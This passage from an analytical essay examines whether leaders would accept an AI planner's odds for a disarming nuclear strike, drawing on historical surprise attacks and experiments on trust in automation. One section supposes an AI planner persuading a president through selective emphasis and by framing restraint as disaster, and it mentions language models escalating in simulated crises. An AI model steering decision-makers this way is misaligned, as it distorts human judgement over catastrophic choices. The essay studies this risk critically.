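A record of military success would also leave out the operations that generals cancelled on the system's advice, and nobody would learn whether those would have failed. The record would consist mostly of attacks that the system had expected to succeed, many of them easy. A leader would learn most from close cases, where the system had put the odds of success near 60 per cent and commanders had gone ahead anyway, but commanders seem to have little reason to do that often enough to produce a useful record.

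## What assurances leaders accepted before past surprise attacks

No leader has yet had to decide whether to launch a disarming strike planned by an AI system, but many have faced that decision about other surprise attacks, relying on assurances from generals, spies or allies. Some of their forces had practised for years, while others depended on intelligence that nobody could test. The leaders who went ahead were rarely close to 99 per cent confident, but most were attacking enemies who could not destroy their country in return.

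### Kennedy and the missiles in Cuba

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and some of President Kennedy's advisers proposed bombing them without warning. This is probably the closest well-documented decision to a disarming strike, because the targets were nuclear missiles whose owner could retaliate. The operation would still have been much smaller than a full disarming strike, since it would have used conventional bombs and left the missiles in the Soviet Union intact.

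On 16 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, favoured a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba whether or not they were ready to fire, according to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The chiefs presumed that Moscow would not start a nuclear war. Four days later their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, planned to tell Kennedy that there was "every reasonable chance" of hitting all the missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*.

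The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was less hopeful. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record his warning that afternoon that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. Taylor mainly argued that this was the last chance, because the Soviets would soon camouflage the missiles. Kennedy agreed that the danger was growing every day, with perhaps fifty missiles ready by mid-December, but said he was ready to go ahead with a naval blockade while the military prepared for a strike.

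The next morning Kennedy heard the case for bombing from General Walter Sweeney, who had drawn up the air plan. Six aircraft would attack each launcher, and about 100 more flights would deal with the air defences. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) records that Sweeney was "certain" the strike would be "successful", but thought it unlikely to destroy all the known missiles even in the best conditions. Taylor said the best the military could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles.

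Sweeney's 90 per cent figure left out the missiles nobody had found. The Americans assumed that about 48 were on the island and had located about 30. Destroying 90 per cent of those 30 would have eliminated only about 56 per cent of the total, leaving three known missiles and 18 unknown ones. The CIA thought that between 8 and 12 missiles were operational. Their crews needed 20 to 40 minutes for the final countdown, and the second wave of bombers would have given them 40 minutes' warning.

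Accounts of the 90 per cent figure soon differed. In *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, CIA director McCone (1962) wrote that McNamara and Taylor could give no "absolute assurance" that all the missiles would be destroyed, and had indicated a 90 per cent probability. A reader could easily take that to mean a 90 per cent chance of destroying every missile. At the chiefs' meeting that afternoon, Taylor asked about the chances of getting the known targets, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force replied "90 percent", according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

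If each of the 30 known missiles had an independent 90 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of destroying them all would be about 4 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 30, the bombers would need about a 99.6 per cent chance against each one. The meaning of an AI system's estimate could change just as easily on its way to a president, especially if the briefing gave the number without defining success.

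The records don't support the conclusion that Kennedy refused the strike because 90 per cent was too low. He had leaned towards the blockade a day before he heard Sweeney. His brother Robert, the attorney general, objected that the strike would resemble Pearl Harbor and that the Soviet response might lead to general nuclear war. McNamara expected the strike to kill several thousand Russians, and he, Taylor and Sweeney all thought that an invasion would have to follow. Taylor complained to the other chiefs about a "Pearl Harbor complex" at the White House. Most of these objections would have applied even if Sweeney had promised to destroy every missile.

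Kennedy could also choose a blockade instead of striking or waiting. It put pressure on Moscow without killing anyone immediately, and he could still bomb later. He told the military to be ready to strike from Monday morning onwards. A leader with such an option gives up less by holding back, and so needs more confidence before striking.

The crisis ended when the Soviet Union agreed to take its missiles home, partly in return for a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. It shipped out 42 missiles, fairly close to the American estimate of 48, but other American estimates were much worse. When the chiefs recommended an attack on 27 October, the CIA believed that the nuclear warheads had not yet arrived. McNamara recalls in Time's *Oct. 27, 1962* that he and his colleagues learned only 30 years later that 162 warheads had been in Cuba. He had also told the council that there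 were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel on the island, when there were about 42,000. Taylor's 90 per cent described only how well the bombers would do against targets they could already see, so it did not account for any of these errors.

### Attacks that forces could practise

Israel's air attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967 was a conventional disarming strike. Egypt parked its aircraft in the open at known bases, so Israeli planners could count them and study the pilots' daily routine. Israeli crews practised on mock airfields in the Negev desert, and ground teams learned to refuel and rearm a jet within minutes. The air force commander, Mordechai Hod, said afterwards that 16 years of planning had gone into the first 80 minutes.

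Prime Minister Levi Eshkol hesitated for about two weeks despite all this preparation. His generals expected to win, and the CIA had independently reached the same view. But Eshkol wanted to be sure of American support, and the authorities were preparing public parks as cemeteries in case the war went badly. Waiting was also dangerous. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed a vital shipping route, and Israel's economy could not function for long with so many of its workers in uniform.

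The first wave used almost all of Israel's combat aircraft and left only about a dozen to defend the country. By the end of the day, Israel had destroyed nearly 300 of Egypt's roughly 420 combat aircraft and lost 19 of its own. It won the war in six days. Destroying about 70 per cent of Egypt's aircraft was enough because the rest could do little to change the result. The same success rate against Russia's deployed strategic warheads would leave more than 500 intact.

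Japan's navy also practised hard before it attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but the results were less comforting. Pilots flew low torpedo runs over Kagoshima Bay, and engineers fitted the torpedoes with wooden fins to keep them from hitting the bottom of the shallow harbour. In a war game that September, the umpires ruled that the Americans had spotted the fleet in time and sunk two of its carriers. A second game with a different approach went better. The Naval General Staff still thought the plan too risky, and agreed to it only after its originator, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, threatened to resign.

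Nobody promised Japan's emperor victory before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In September 1941 the chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, compared Japan to a sick patient who would probably die without an operation but might also die from it. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and the navy was using up its reserves. Yamamoto, who conceived the attack, expected to do well for six months to a year but had no confidence beyond that.

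The attack on Pearl Harbor went better than it had in the war games. It sank or damaged all eight American battleships there, while Japan lost 29 aircraft. But the American carriers were at sea, six of the battleships returned to service, and Japan lost the war. The rehearsals had helped the Japanese navy predict whether its torpedoes would run properly in shallow water, but not how the United States would respond.

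Japan's leaders accepted poor odds because they thought waiting would ruin the country anyway. This is the clearest example of leaders requiring less confidence in an attack when they expect waiting to be disastrous. It is also a warning, because they had largely created their predicament by refusing to give up their conquests in China. An AI adviser that took such a refusal for granted might recommend an attack when it should suggest reconsidering the refusal.

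### A rehearsed raid on an uncertain target

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but it had no clear photograph of him there. One analyst put the chance at 95 per cent, others were closer to 80 or 60, and members of a separate review team went as low as 40. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, told President Obama that the circumstantial case had been stronger for banned weapons in Iraq, which turned out to have none.

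Obama decided that the odds were about 50–50. He later said that the percentages disguised the uncertainty more than they informed him. That seems a little unfair to the analysts, because their disagreement was useful information. An average of 70 per cent would have hidden how much each person's estimate depended on their memory of Iraq.

Special forces could rehearse the raid, unlike the search for bin Laden, and they practised in the United States on full-size models of his compound. But the models had chain-link fencing where the compound had solid walls. During the raid, the walls trapped the air beneath one of the helicopters, which lost lift and crashed. Nobody was seriously hurt. The team carried on, killed bin Laden, and left in the other helicopter and a spare waiting nearby.

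In 1980 the United States sent eight helicopters to rescue hostages in Iran. The mission needed at least six, but only five were still fit to continue when the team reached a staging point in the desert, so the commander cancelled it. Eight servicemen then died in a collision during the withdrawal. A military review noted that the units had never rehearsed the whole operation together.

Rehearsal could not raise the raid's chance of success above the chance that the intelligence about bin Laden's location was right. If there was a 50 per cent chance that he was there and a 90 per cent chance that the team could carry out the raid, the overall odds were 45 per cent. Obama could accept such odds because failure would have meant dead soldiers, a bitter quarrel with Pakistan and perhaps a ruined presidency, but not the loss of American cities.

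### Fifteen years of work on one mountain

The United States prepared for years before it bombed Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow on 22 June 2025. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that a defence agency had begun studying the site in 2009. Engineers developed a 13-tonne bomb for such targets and dropped full-scale versions on realistic replicas. They also ran so many simulations that, in its early days, the programme was secretly the largest user of supercomputer time in the United States.

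Trump reportedly asked his advisers whether the bombs would work. Pentagon officials were confident, although some experts inside and outside the government doubted that conventional bombs could reach the deepest halls. B-2 bombers dropped twelve bombs on two ventilation shafts. At each shaft, one bomb removed the concrete cover, four went down the hole, and the sixth was a backup in case an earlier one failed. Caine said the weapons had performed as designed.

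People then disagreed about what the attack had achieved. Trump said it had "obliterated" the Iranian sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in an early report, with low confidence, that it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months, while the CIA's director said rebuilding would take years. International inspectors could not locate about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some of which Iran might have moved before the attack.

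The strike on Fordow is probably the best modern example of modelling and component tests supporting an attack nobody had tried before. The engineers' confidence in the bomb appears to have been justified. But Fordow could not move, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with if the bombs failed. Even with satellites watching the site afterwards, American agencies could not quickly agree on the result. A leader who had just attacked a nuclear power would have only minutes to find out whether any of its weapons had survived.

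### Advisers who made the same mistake

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its security service, the FSB, reportedly told President Putin that the Ukrainian government would soon collapse. Some FSB officers reportedly chose apartments in Kyiv for themselves. Russian troops had exercised near the border for months, but those exercises could not show how Ukrainians would respond. Many of the soldiers did not know they were about to fight a war.

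Russian forces failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area within about six weeks. No reliable record shows whether anyone gave Putin odds of success, or what those odds were. Most of what outsiders know about the FSB's advice comes from Western and Ukrainian officials, who had reason to make the agency look foolish. Still, the plan makes little sense unless Putin expected weak resistance, because he sent too few troops to conquer a country that fought back.

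A second opinion from Washington might not have corrected him. American intelligence had predicted the invasion, yet General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The two rival governments had different sources, but both underestimated Ukraine's will to fight. Six months earlier, American analysts had made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan, where the army collapsed much faster than most of them expected.

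AI systems trained on such assessments could repeat these errors. In a disarming strike, the equivalent question would be whether a submarine captain who had lost contact with home would fire. A planner could learn much more from satellites about the submarine's base than about the captain's state of mind.

### What Trump heard before attacking Iran

*Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times account in The Irish Times, describes how advisers briefed Trump before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the White House on 11 February, the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, argued for attacking. His team presented victory as almost certain. They expected to destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme within weeks, and thought Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. Netanyahu's central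 argument was that waiting was riskier than attacking, because Iran would use the time to build more missiles.

American analysts checked the plan overnight. They judged that the United States and Israel could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple its forces, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were unrealistic. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, called the hopes for regime change "farcical", and Caine told Trump that the Israelis habitually oversold their plans.

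Trump responded by dropping the doubtful aims from his decision. He said regime change would be "their problem", and he remained interested in the parts that the analysts thought possible. A leader can meet a confidence threshold by choosing an easier definition of success. When the attack began, though, Trump publicly called on Iranians to overthrow their government.

Caine clearly warned the president that a war would use up scarce missile interceptors and that Iran might block the strait, but he never told him not to attack. He also mentioned that the United States had a nearly unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs, and Trump seemed to think that this cancelled out the warnings. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising another New York Times report, says Caine warned of significant American casualties at a meeting on 18 February. Days later, Trump wrote that Caine thought a war would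 be "something easily won".

Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Ahead of strikes, Trump was told Iran attack is high risk*, published similar evidence on the day the attack began, before anyone knew how the war would go. The timing matters because officials who talk to reporters after a costly decision have reasons to present themselves as doubters. Their sources said that briefers had described the operation as high-risk and high-reward, and that the Pentagon's planning did not appear to guarantee the outcome. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026) also argues that the intelligence agencies warned of the dangers.

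Trump's recent successes probably persuaded him more than any forecast did. Iran had responded weakly to the bombing of Fordow, and in January American commandos had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked Trump how he knew the war would turn out all right, he answered, "Because it always is." Leaders could come to trust an AI planner in the same way after it had planned a string of successful raids.

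The decision was also hurried because the chance to strike would be brief. In late February, intelligence showed that Khamenei and other leaders would soon meet above ground in daylight. At the final meeting before Trump decided, Vice-President JD Vance called the war a bad idea but promised to support it, and several others deferred to the president or gave no opinion. Trump approved the attack the next day.

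Khamenei was among the dead, but the war also led to what The Irish Times calls the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. The AI-assisted campaign against Iran's missiles is more relevant to a disarming strike. In June, Trump estimated that Iran had 21 or 22 per cent of its missiles left, according to AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*. By November, American intelligence estimated that it had 1,500 to 2,500, and even the lower figure was more than half of the estimated pre-war stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

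New production cannot easily explain the difference. If 1,500 was more than half of the original stock, Iran started with fewer than 3,000 missiles, and 22 per cent of that is at most 660. Iran can build about 50 a month, so it might have added about 250 by November, for a total of about 900. Either Trump's figure was too low or the later estimate is too high. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that officials described the later estimate as a low-confidence assessment. After months of war against a much weaker country, the United States still could not estimate Iran's remaining missiles to within 1,000.

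### A computer that scored the balance of power

The closest precedent for leaders receiving a machine's assessment of nuclear danger is RYAN, a Soviet computer program named after the Russian term for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, reportedly developed it in the 1970s to warn when the Soviet Union was becoming so weak that the United States might attack. The main account of the program is a 1990 report by an advisory board to the American president, which the National Archives has released with some passages blacked out.

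About 200 KGB employees fed the program data on everything from weapons to the labour force. It combined 40,000 weighted items into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The program's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score was down to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

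Nobody could have validated those thresholds. The designers reportedly chose factors that they thought had been decisive in the Second World War, and they had no record of nuclear first strikes to show that a score of 40 was more dangerous than 50. The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders anyway because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The KGB had told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance without such a program, so the leaders may have had little to check the model against.

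The Politburo reportedly received monthly reports based on the model, but the board could not tell how much influence they had and found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the scores. By 1984 the score was far below the supposedly safe level, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Its leaders may have doubted the program, or they may have believed it and thought that a war would be even worse than weakness.

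Historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was. RYAN was also the name of a wider effort by Soviet-bloc spies to look for preparations for an attack. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that this effort was nowhere near operational in November 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer supposedly brought the world close to war. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, maintains that the confrontation that year was a real crisis.

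The computer model and Miles's argument could both be part of the story. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) records KGB officers discussing a new detection system with their East German colleagues as late as August 1984, which suggests the spying effort was still developing. But a CIA study on the website of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation mentions a KGB computer estimate from early 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. The model could have been producing gloomy results for years before the wider network was ready.

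The United States learned about the program too late to take it into account. The advisory board PFIAB reports that the most important information reached American analysts only in 1987. Today a government might also be unaware that a rival's leaders were getting warnings of danger from their planning software, and might hold an exercise or move its submarines at an especially dangerous time.

### What the cases can show

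The table leaves out RYAN, because no attack followed and its scores were not odds of success.

| Case | What forces had practised | What the leader heard | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Torpedo runs and war games | Heavy losses possible, no promise of final victory | Attack | Early success, then defeat |
| Cuba, 1962 | General bombing skills | 90% of known missiles at best | Blockade | Soviet missiles withdrawn |
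| Egypt, 1967 | The attack, on mock airfields | Generals confident of victory | Attack after a delay | About 70% of aircraft destroyed in a day |
| Bin Laden, 2011 | The raid, on full-size models | 40% to 95% chance that he was there | Raid | Bin Laden killed, one helicopter lost |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Large exercises | Quick collapse, reportedly | Invasion | Failure to take Kyiv |
| Fordow, 2025 | Bomb tests and simulations | Pentagon confident in the bomb | Attack | Bombs worked, damage disputed |
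| Iran, 2026 | Earlier strikes on Iran | High risk, high reward | Attack | Khamenei killed, many missiles left |

These cases are good evidence that leaders will launch a surprise attack without near-certainty of success. Obama acted on roughly even odds, and Japan's leaders went to war without anyone promising them victory. Nor did leaders require a complete rehearsal. They seem to have cared at least as much about what would happen if they waited as about their chance of success, and recent victories could make a risky plan look safer than it was.

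But most of these attackers could survive failure. Israel took the greatest immediate risk, in 1967, and it would still have had an army if its air strike had failed. Cuba is the only case in the table where the leader thought the attack itself might lead to nuclear war, and he decided against it. Pakistan had nuclear weapons in 2011, but a single night raid gave it no sensible reason to use them. Leaders' willingness to gamble on ordinary wars is therefore weak evidence of whether they would risk losing several cities.

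The collection is also biased towards attacks that happened, because those are much easier for historians to find. Suppose 100 leaders received assurances about possible surprise attacks and only ten went ahead. If historians knew about all ten attacks but only five of the 90 refusals, two-thirds of the leaders in their records would have accepted the assurances, when the true share was one in ten. Kennedy's refusal is famous partly because his advisers took careful notes and the government eventually released them.

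Even a recent refusal can be hard to interpret. In May 2026 Trump said he had called off a new attack on Iran and had been "an hour away" from ordering it. But American officials told reporters that he had not decided to strike, according to Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026). He held back partly because Gulf leaders feared that Iran would retaliate against their oil facilities. Nobody outside the government knows what chance of success his generals had given him, or whether a higher one would have made any difference.

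## What experiments and wargames show about trust and risk

In a real decision, a leader's belief in a plan is hard to separate from fear of waiting and reluctance to kill. Experimenters can change one of these at a time, for example by raising the stated odds of success or by saying that the same advice came from a computer. The evidence comes from students, members of the public, officers at military colleges and a few serving officials, because nobody can run such an experiment on a president about to start a nuclear war.

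### The pull of certainty

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), they report that 80 per cent took the certain 3,000, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When they divided both probabilities by four, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this tendency to give extra weight to a sure outcome the certainty effect.

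The effect suggests that raising a plan's odds of success from 97 to 100 per cent would impress a leader much more than raising them from 60 to 63. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to the choices of 25 graduate students. It implies that people treat a 1 per cent chance of a loss roughly like a 4 per cent chance, and a 5 per cent chance like an 11 per cent chance.

The certainty effect could change the confidence threshold. In the earlier calculation, a leader who put the harm from waiting at 20 needed an 80.8 per cent chance of success. If the leader saw that 20 as a sure loss and gave the risk of a failed strike the extra weight in the formula, the threshold would rise to about 88 per cent. But the 20 may instead come from an 18 per cent chance of being attacked. The leader would then exaggerate that danger too, and the two distortions would almost cancel, leaving the threshold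 at about 81 per cent. The certainty effect therefore discourages a strike mainly when the outcome of waiting seems certain.

People also tend to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. When Kahneman and Tversky replaced the prizes with losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to losing 3,000 for certain. Japan's leaders saw their choice in 1941 much like this, as one between a gamble and a certain loss. A leader who felt sure of losing the country's deterrent might accept odds that would have seemed absurd a year earlier.

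Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND, described a preference for known odds over unknown ones, now called ambiguity aversion, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In one example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. If drawing a red ball wins $100, most people would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, and they still prefer that urn if the prize is for a black ball instead. No estimate of the unknown mixture can justify both choices, because if fewer than half the balls are red, more than half must be black. Ellsberg tried his examples on colleagues informally, and later experimenters found the same pattern in many groups of students.

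A disarming strike resembles the urn with the unknown mixture, because nobody can know how good the planner's model of the enemy is. Ambiguity aversion should make a leader hesitate. But a report that puts the chance of success at 97.3 per cent could make the odds look as well known as those of a coin toss, and the leader might then feel less doubt than the evidence justifies. Waiting is ambiguous too, because nobody can calculate the chance that a frightened rival will attack.

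### When the odds of success change

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested how much the odds of success affect support for using nuclear weapons. They asked a sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons, and both attacks would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success. When the conventional strike was equally likely to work, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear one. That rose to almost 40 per cent when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance of success, and to about half when it had a 45 per cent chance.

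*Atomic Aversion* concludes that the American public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judges them mostly by their military usefulness. If leaders thought the same way, a more convincing assurance from an AI system could make a real difference to their decision. But the terrorists in the experiment's story could not destroy American cities in return. In later experiments on the American and Indian public, which a researcher described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear attacks, even when a foreign country carried them out, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

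Averages also hide large differences between people. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on online survey experiments begun in 2019, found no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war. Choices depended heavily on the situation and on personal quirks. The researchers also examined the influence of politics, sex and a desire to punish. The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, so averages may be a poor guide to what a president would do.

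### Officials who were too sure

Before an assurance reaches a leader, officials have to judge whether it is believable. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. They attended four military colleges, where most officers are at or near the rank of colonel. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

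Statements that the officials thought 90 per cent likely to be true were true only 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average score was 0.280 on the scale used for the AI forecasts discussed earlier, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.25 by answering 50 per cent to everything. The best AI model in those tests did clearly better than that, but it answered different questions, so one cannot tell from the scores which would be the better adviser. A leader who dismissed an AI system for being badly calibrated could end up relying on people who were worse calibrated.

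The officials also found it easier to believe that something was true than that it was false. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110 per cent. A president who asked only "Will the strike succeed?" might therefore get an overly optimistic answer. It would be better to also ask another group how likely it was that some of the enemy's weapons would survive, and check whether the two answers added up to 100 per cent.

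Some officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident their predecessors had been, which improved their average score to 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. They still scored worse than someone who always answered 50 per cent would have.

These were quick answers to survey questions, and officials preparing a nuclear strike would take much more care. Friedman mentions a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. Careful review may correct overconfidence, or that unit may have been unusually cautious. The surveyed officials were even more overconfident about predictions than about facts, which is a bad sign for judging a plan that nobody has tried.

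Giving leaders a number may make them more careful. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found in experiments that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and keener to gather more information, than those who received vague words. This is evidence that a precise figure does not automatically persuade people. But the decisions in the experiments had much lower stakes than a nuclear strike, and a figure such as 97 per cent might have a different effect from a lower one.

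### Advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when it beats human judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

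People who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after receiving the AI system's input. The chance was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. A president who used AI every day but knew little about how it worked might be in that middle group.

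The experiment also varied what members of the public were told about the AI system's testing. Some read that the system had undergone extensive testing for the task, and others read that it was still being tested. Reading about extensive testing made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer, though the effect was larger among those who already trusted AI.

Future officers also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. When the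 AI system was wrong, the cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians.

This is encouraging, but cadets are at the start of their careers, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier, when AI was less familiar. Caring about testing also helps only if people get an accurate description of what was tested. A plan for a disarming strike might come with thousands of pages of successful tests of its parts, which a busy officer could easily take as proof that someone had tested the whole plan.

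Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians each rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That result is harder to interpret because some people counted as rejecting correct advice may have had the right answer from the start. The total number of trials is about what the design would produce if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the person already agreed with the AI.

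Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey provide better evidence of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), they asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. In one experiment, about two-thirds of those who had not seen the model make forecasts chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the participants, but they forgave the mistakes they saw it make less readily than they forgave a human's.

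The result implies that a lack of testing could make leaders trust a plan more, because tests expose mistakes and people who see mistakes lose trust. An AI planner that had never attempted a disarming strike would have no failed strikes on record. A leader might trust it more than a missile-defence system that had missed its target on live television, even though there would be much better evidence of what the missile-defence system could do.

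Senior officers seem to trust military AI only under certain conditions. In *Trust but verify* (2024), Paul Lushenko describes his October 2023 survey of nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in an imaginary AI-enabled military technology in nine scenarios, which randomly varied its accuracy, its independence from human control, the number of civilians it killed and other details.

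*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports officers' trust in AI technology on a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 when the technology was most precise and 0.59 when it was moderately precise. It was 0.68 when the technology shared control with a person and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when the technology caused the most civilian deaths. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made little difference, so the officers did not seem ready to lower their standards just to keep up in an arms race.

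One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent" from a strike system that no human was accountable for. That threshold might be sensible for a drone, but it would be far too low for a plan that needed hundreds of separate attacks to succeed. The officers were also rating battlefield technology in a conventional war, and the survey did not ask about nuclear weapons. Lushenko argues that their attitudes probably carry over to strategic decisions, but the survey did not test that.

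In a more worrying follow-up survey, nearly 500 cadets training to be officers at American universities trusted AI more than the senior officers did. Lushenko found that they were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed a great deal to the mission. An AI system designed to remove a rival's whole nuclear arsenal would contribute enormously if it worked, but nobody could measure its accuracy.

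Holding people accountable can make them check automation more. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer bad instructions. In an earlier experiment with professional airline pilots, telling the pilots that they were accountable made little difference, but those who felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation.

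A president ordering a nuclear strike would presumably feel responsible for it, which should encourage him to question the plan. But he might have only the planner's own data for checking the number of submarines at sea, whereas a pilot can check a warning against another instrument.

### Whether a leader could be talked into it

A leader might also come to trust the plan because the AI system argued for it well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A planning system with similar skill might sway a president more than the generals who opposed its plan.

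In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A president might question an AI planner for hours, and it could explain each missile's route, describe the fallback for each failure and answer every objection. After fifty good answers, the president might feel that the plan had passed a severe test, even though every answer relied on the same untested model of the enemy. The system could build this confidence without lying, by emphasizing its successful air campaigns and mathematical proofs, which are real achievements but weak evidence about hidden submarines. It could also present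 backing down as a disaster, as language models did in the simulated crises described earlier.

Persuading a president to launch a strike would be very different from persuading a citizen in these experiments. Someone who gives to charity after a persuasive conversation risks little. A president would have advisers who disagreed, and could ask another AI system to argue against the strike. Persuasion would be most dangerous if the leader already wanted to attack, or if the advisers had all consulted the same system before the meeting.

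### Restraint in government wargames

Wargames resemble a real crisis more closely than surveys do because several people have to agree on a decision. For *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of Cold War games played by American officials, officers and other experts. He found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. They worried about retaliation, but also about their country's reputation and whether the weapons would achieve anything useful.

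The players in Pauly's wargames were strikingly more restrained than the public in the al-Qaeda experiment. Experience may make people more cautious, or group discussion may raise objections that someone answering a survey alone would miss. Pauly's evidence for elite restraint is some of the best available. But many of the players held back partly because nuclear use seemed impractical, and an AI system's assurance would be meant to answer that objection. The games therefore cannot show how the same people would have responded to a credible offer to disarm the Soviet Union.

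### A secret way into the enemy's command network

The closest experiment to the offer of an untestable, AI-planned disarming strike was a wargame that did not involve AI. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran it with 580 players in 115 teams for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They held sessions at places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories, and in Thailand, Norway and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, 27 per cent had experience in government, and 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts. The players were much more experienced than the general public, but few would ever advise a president.

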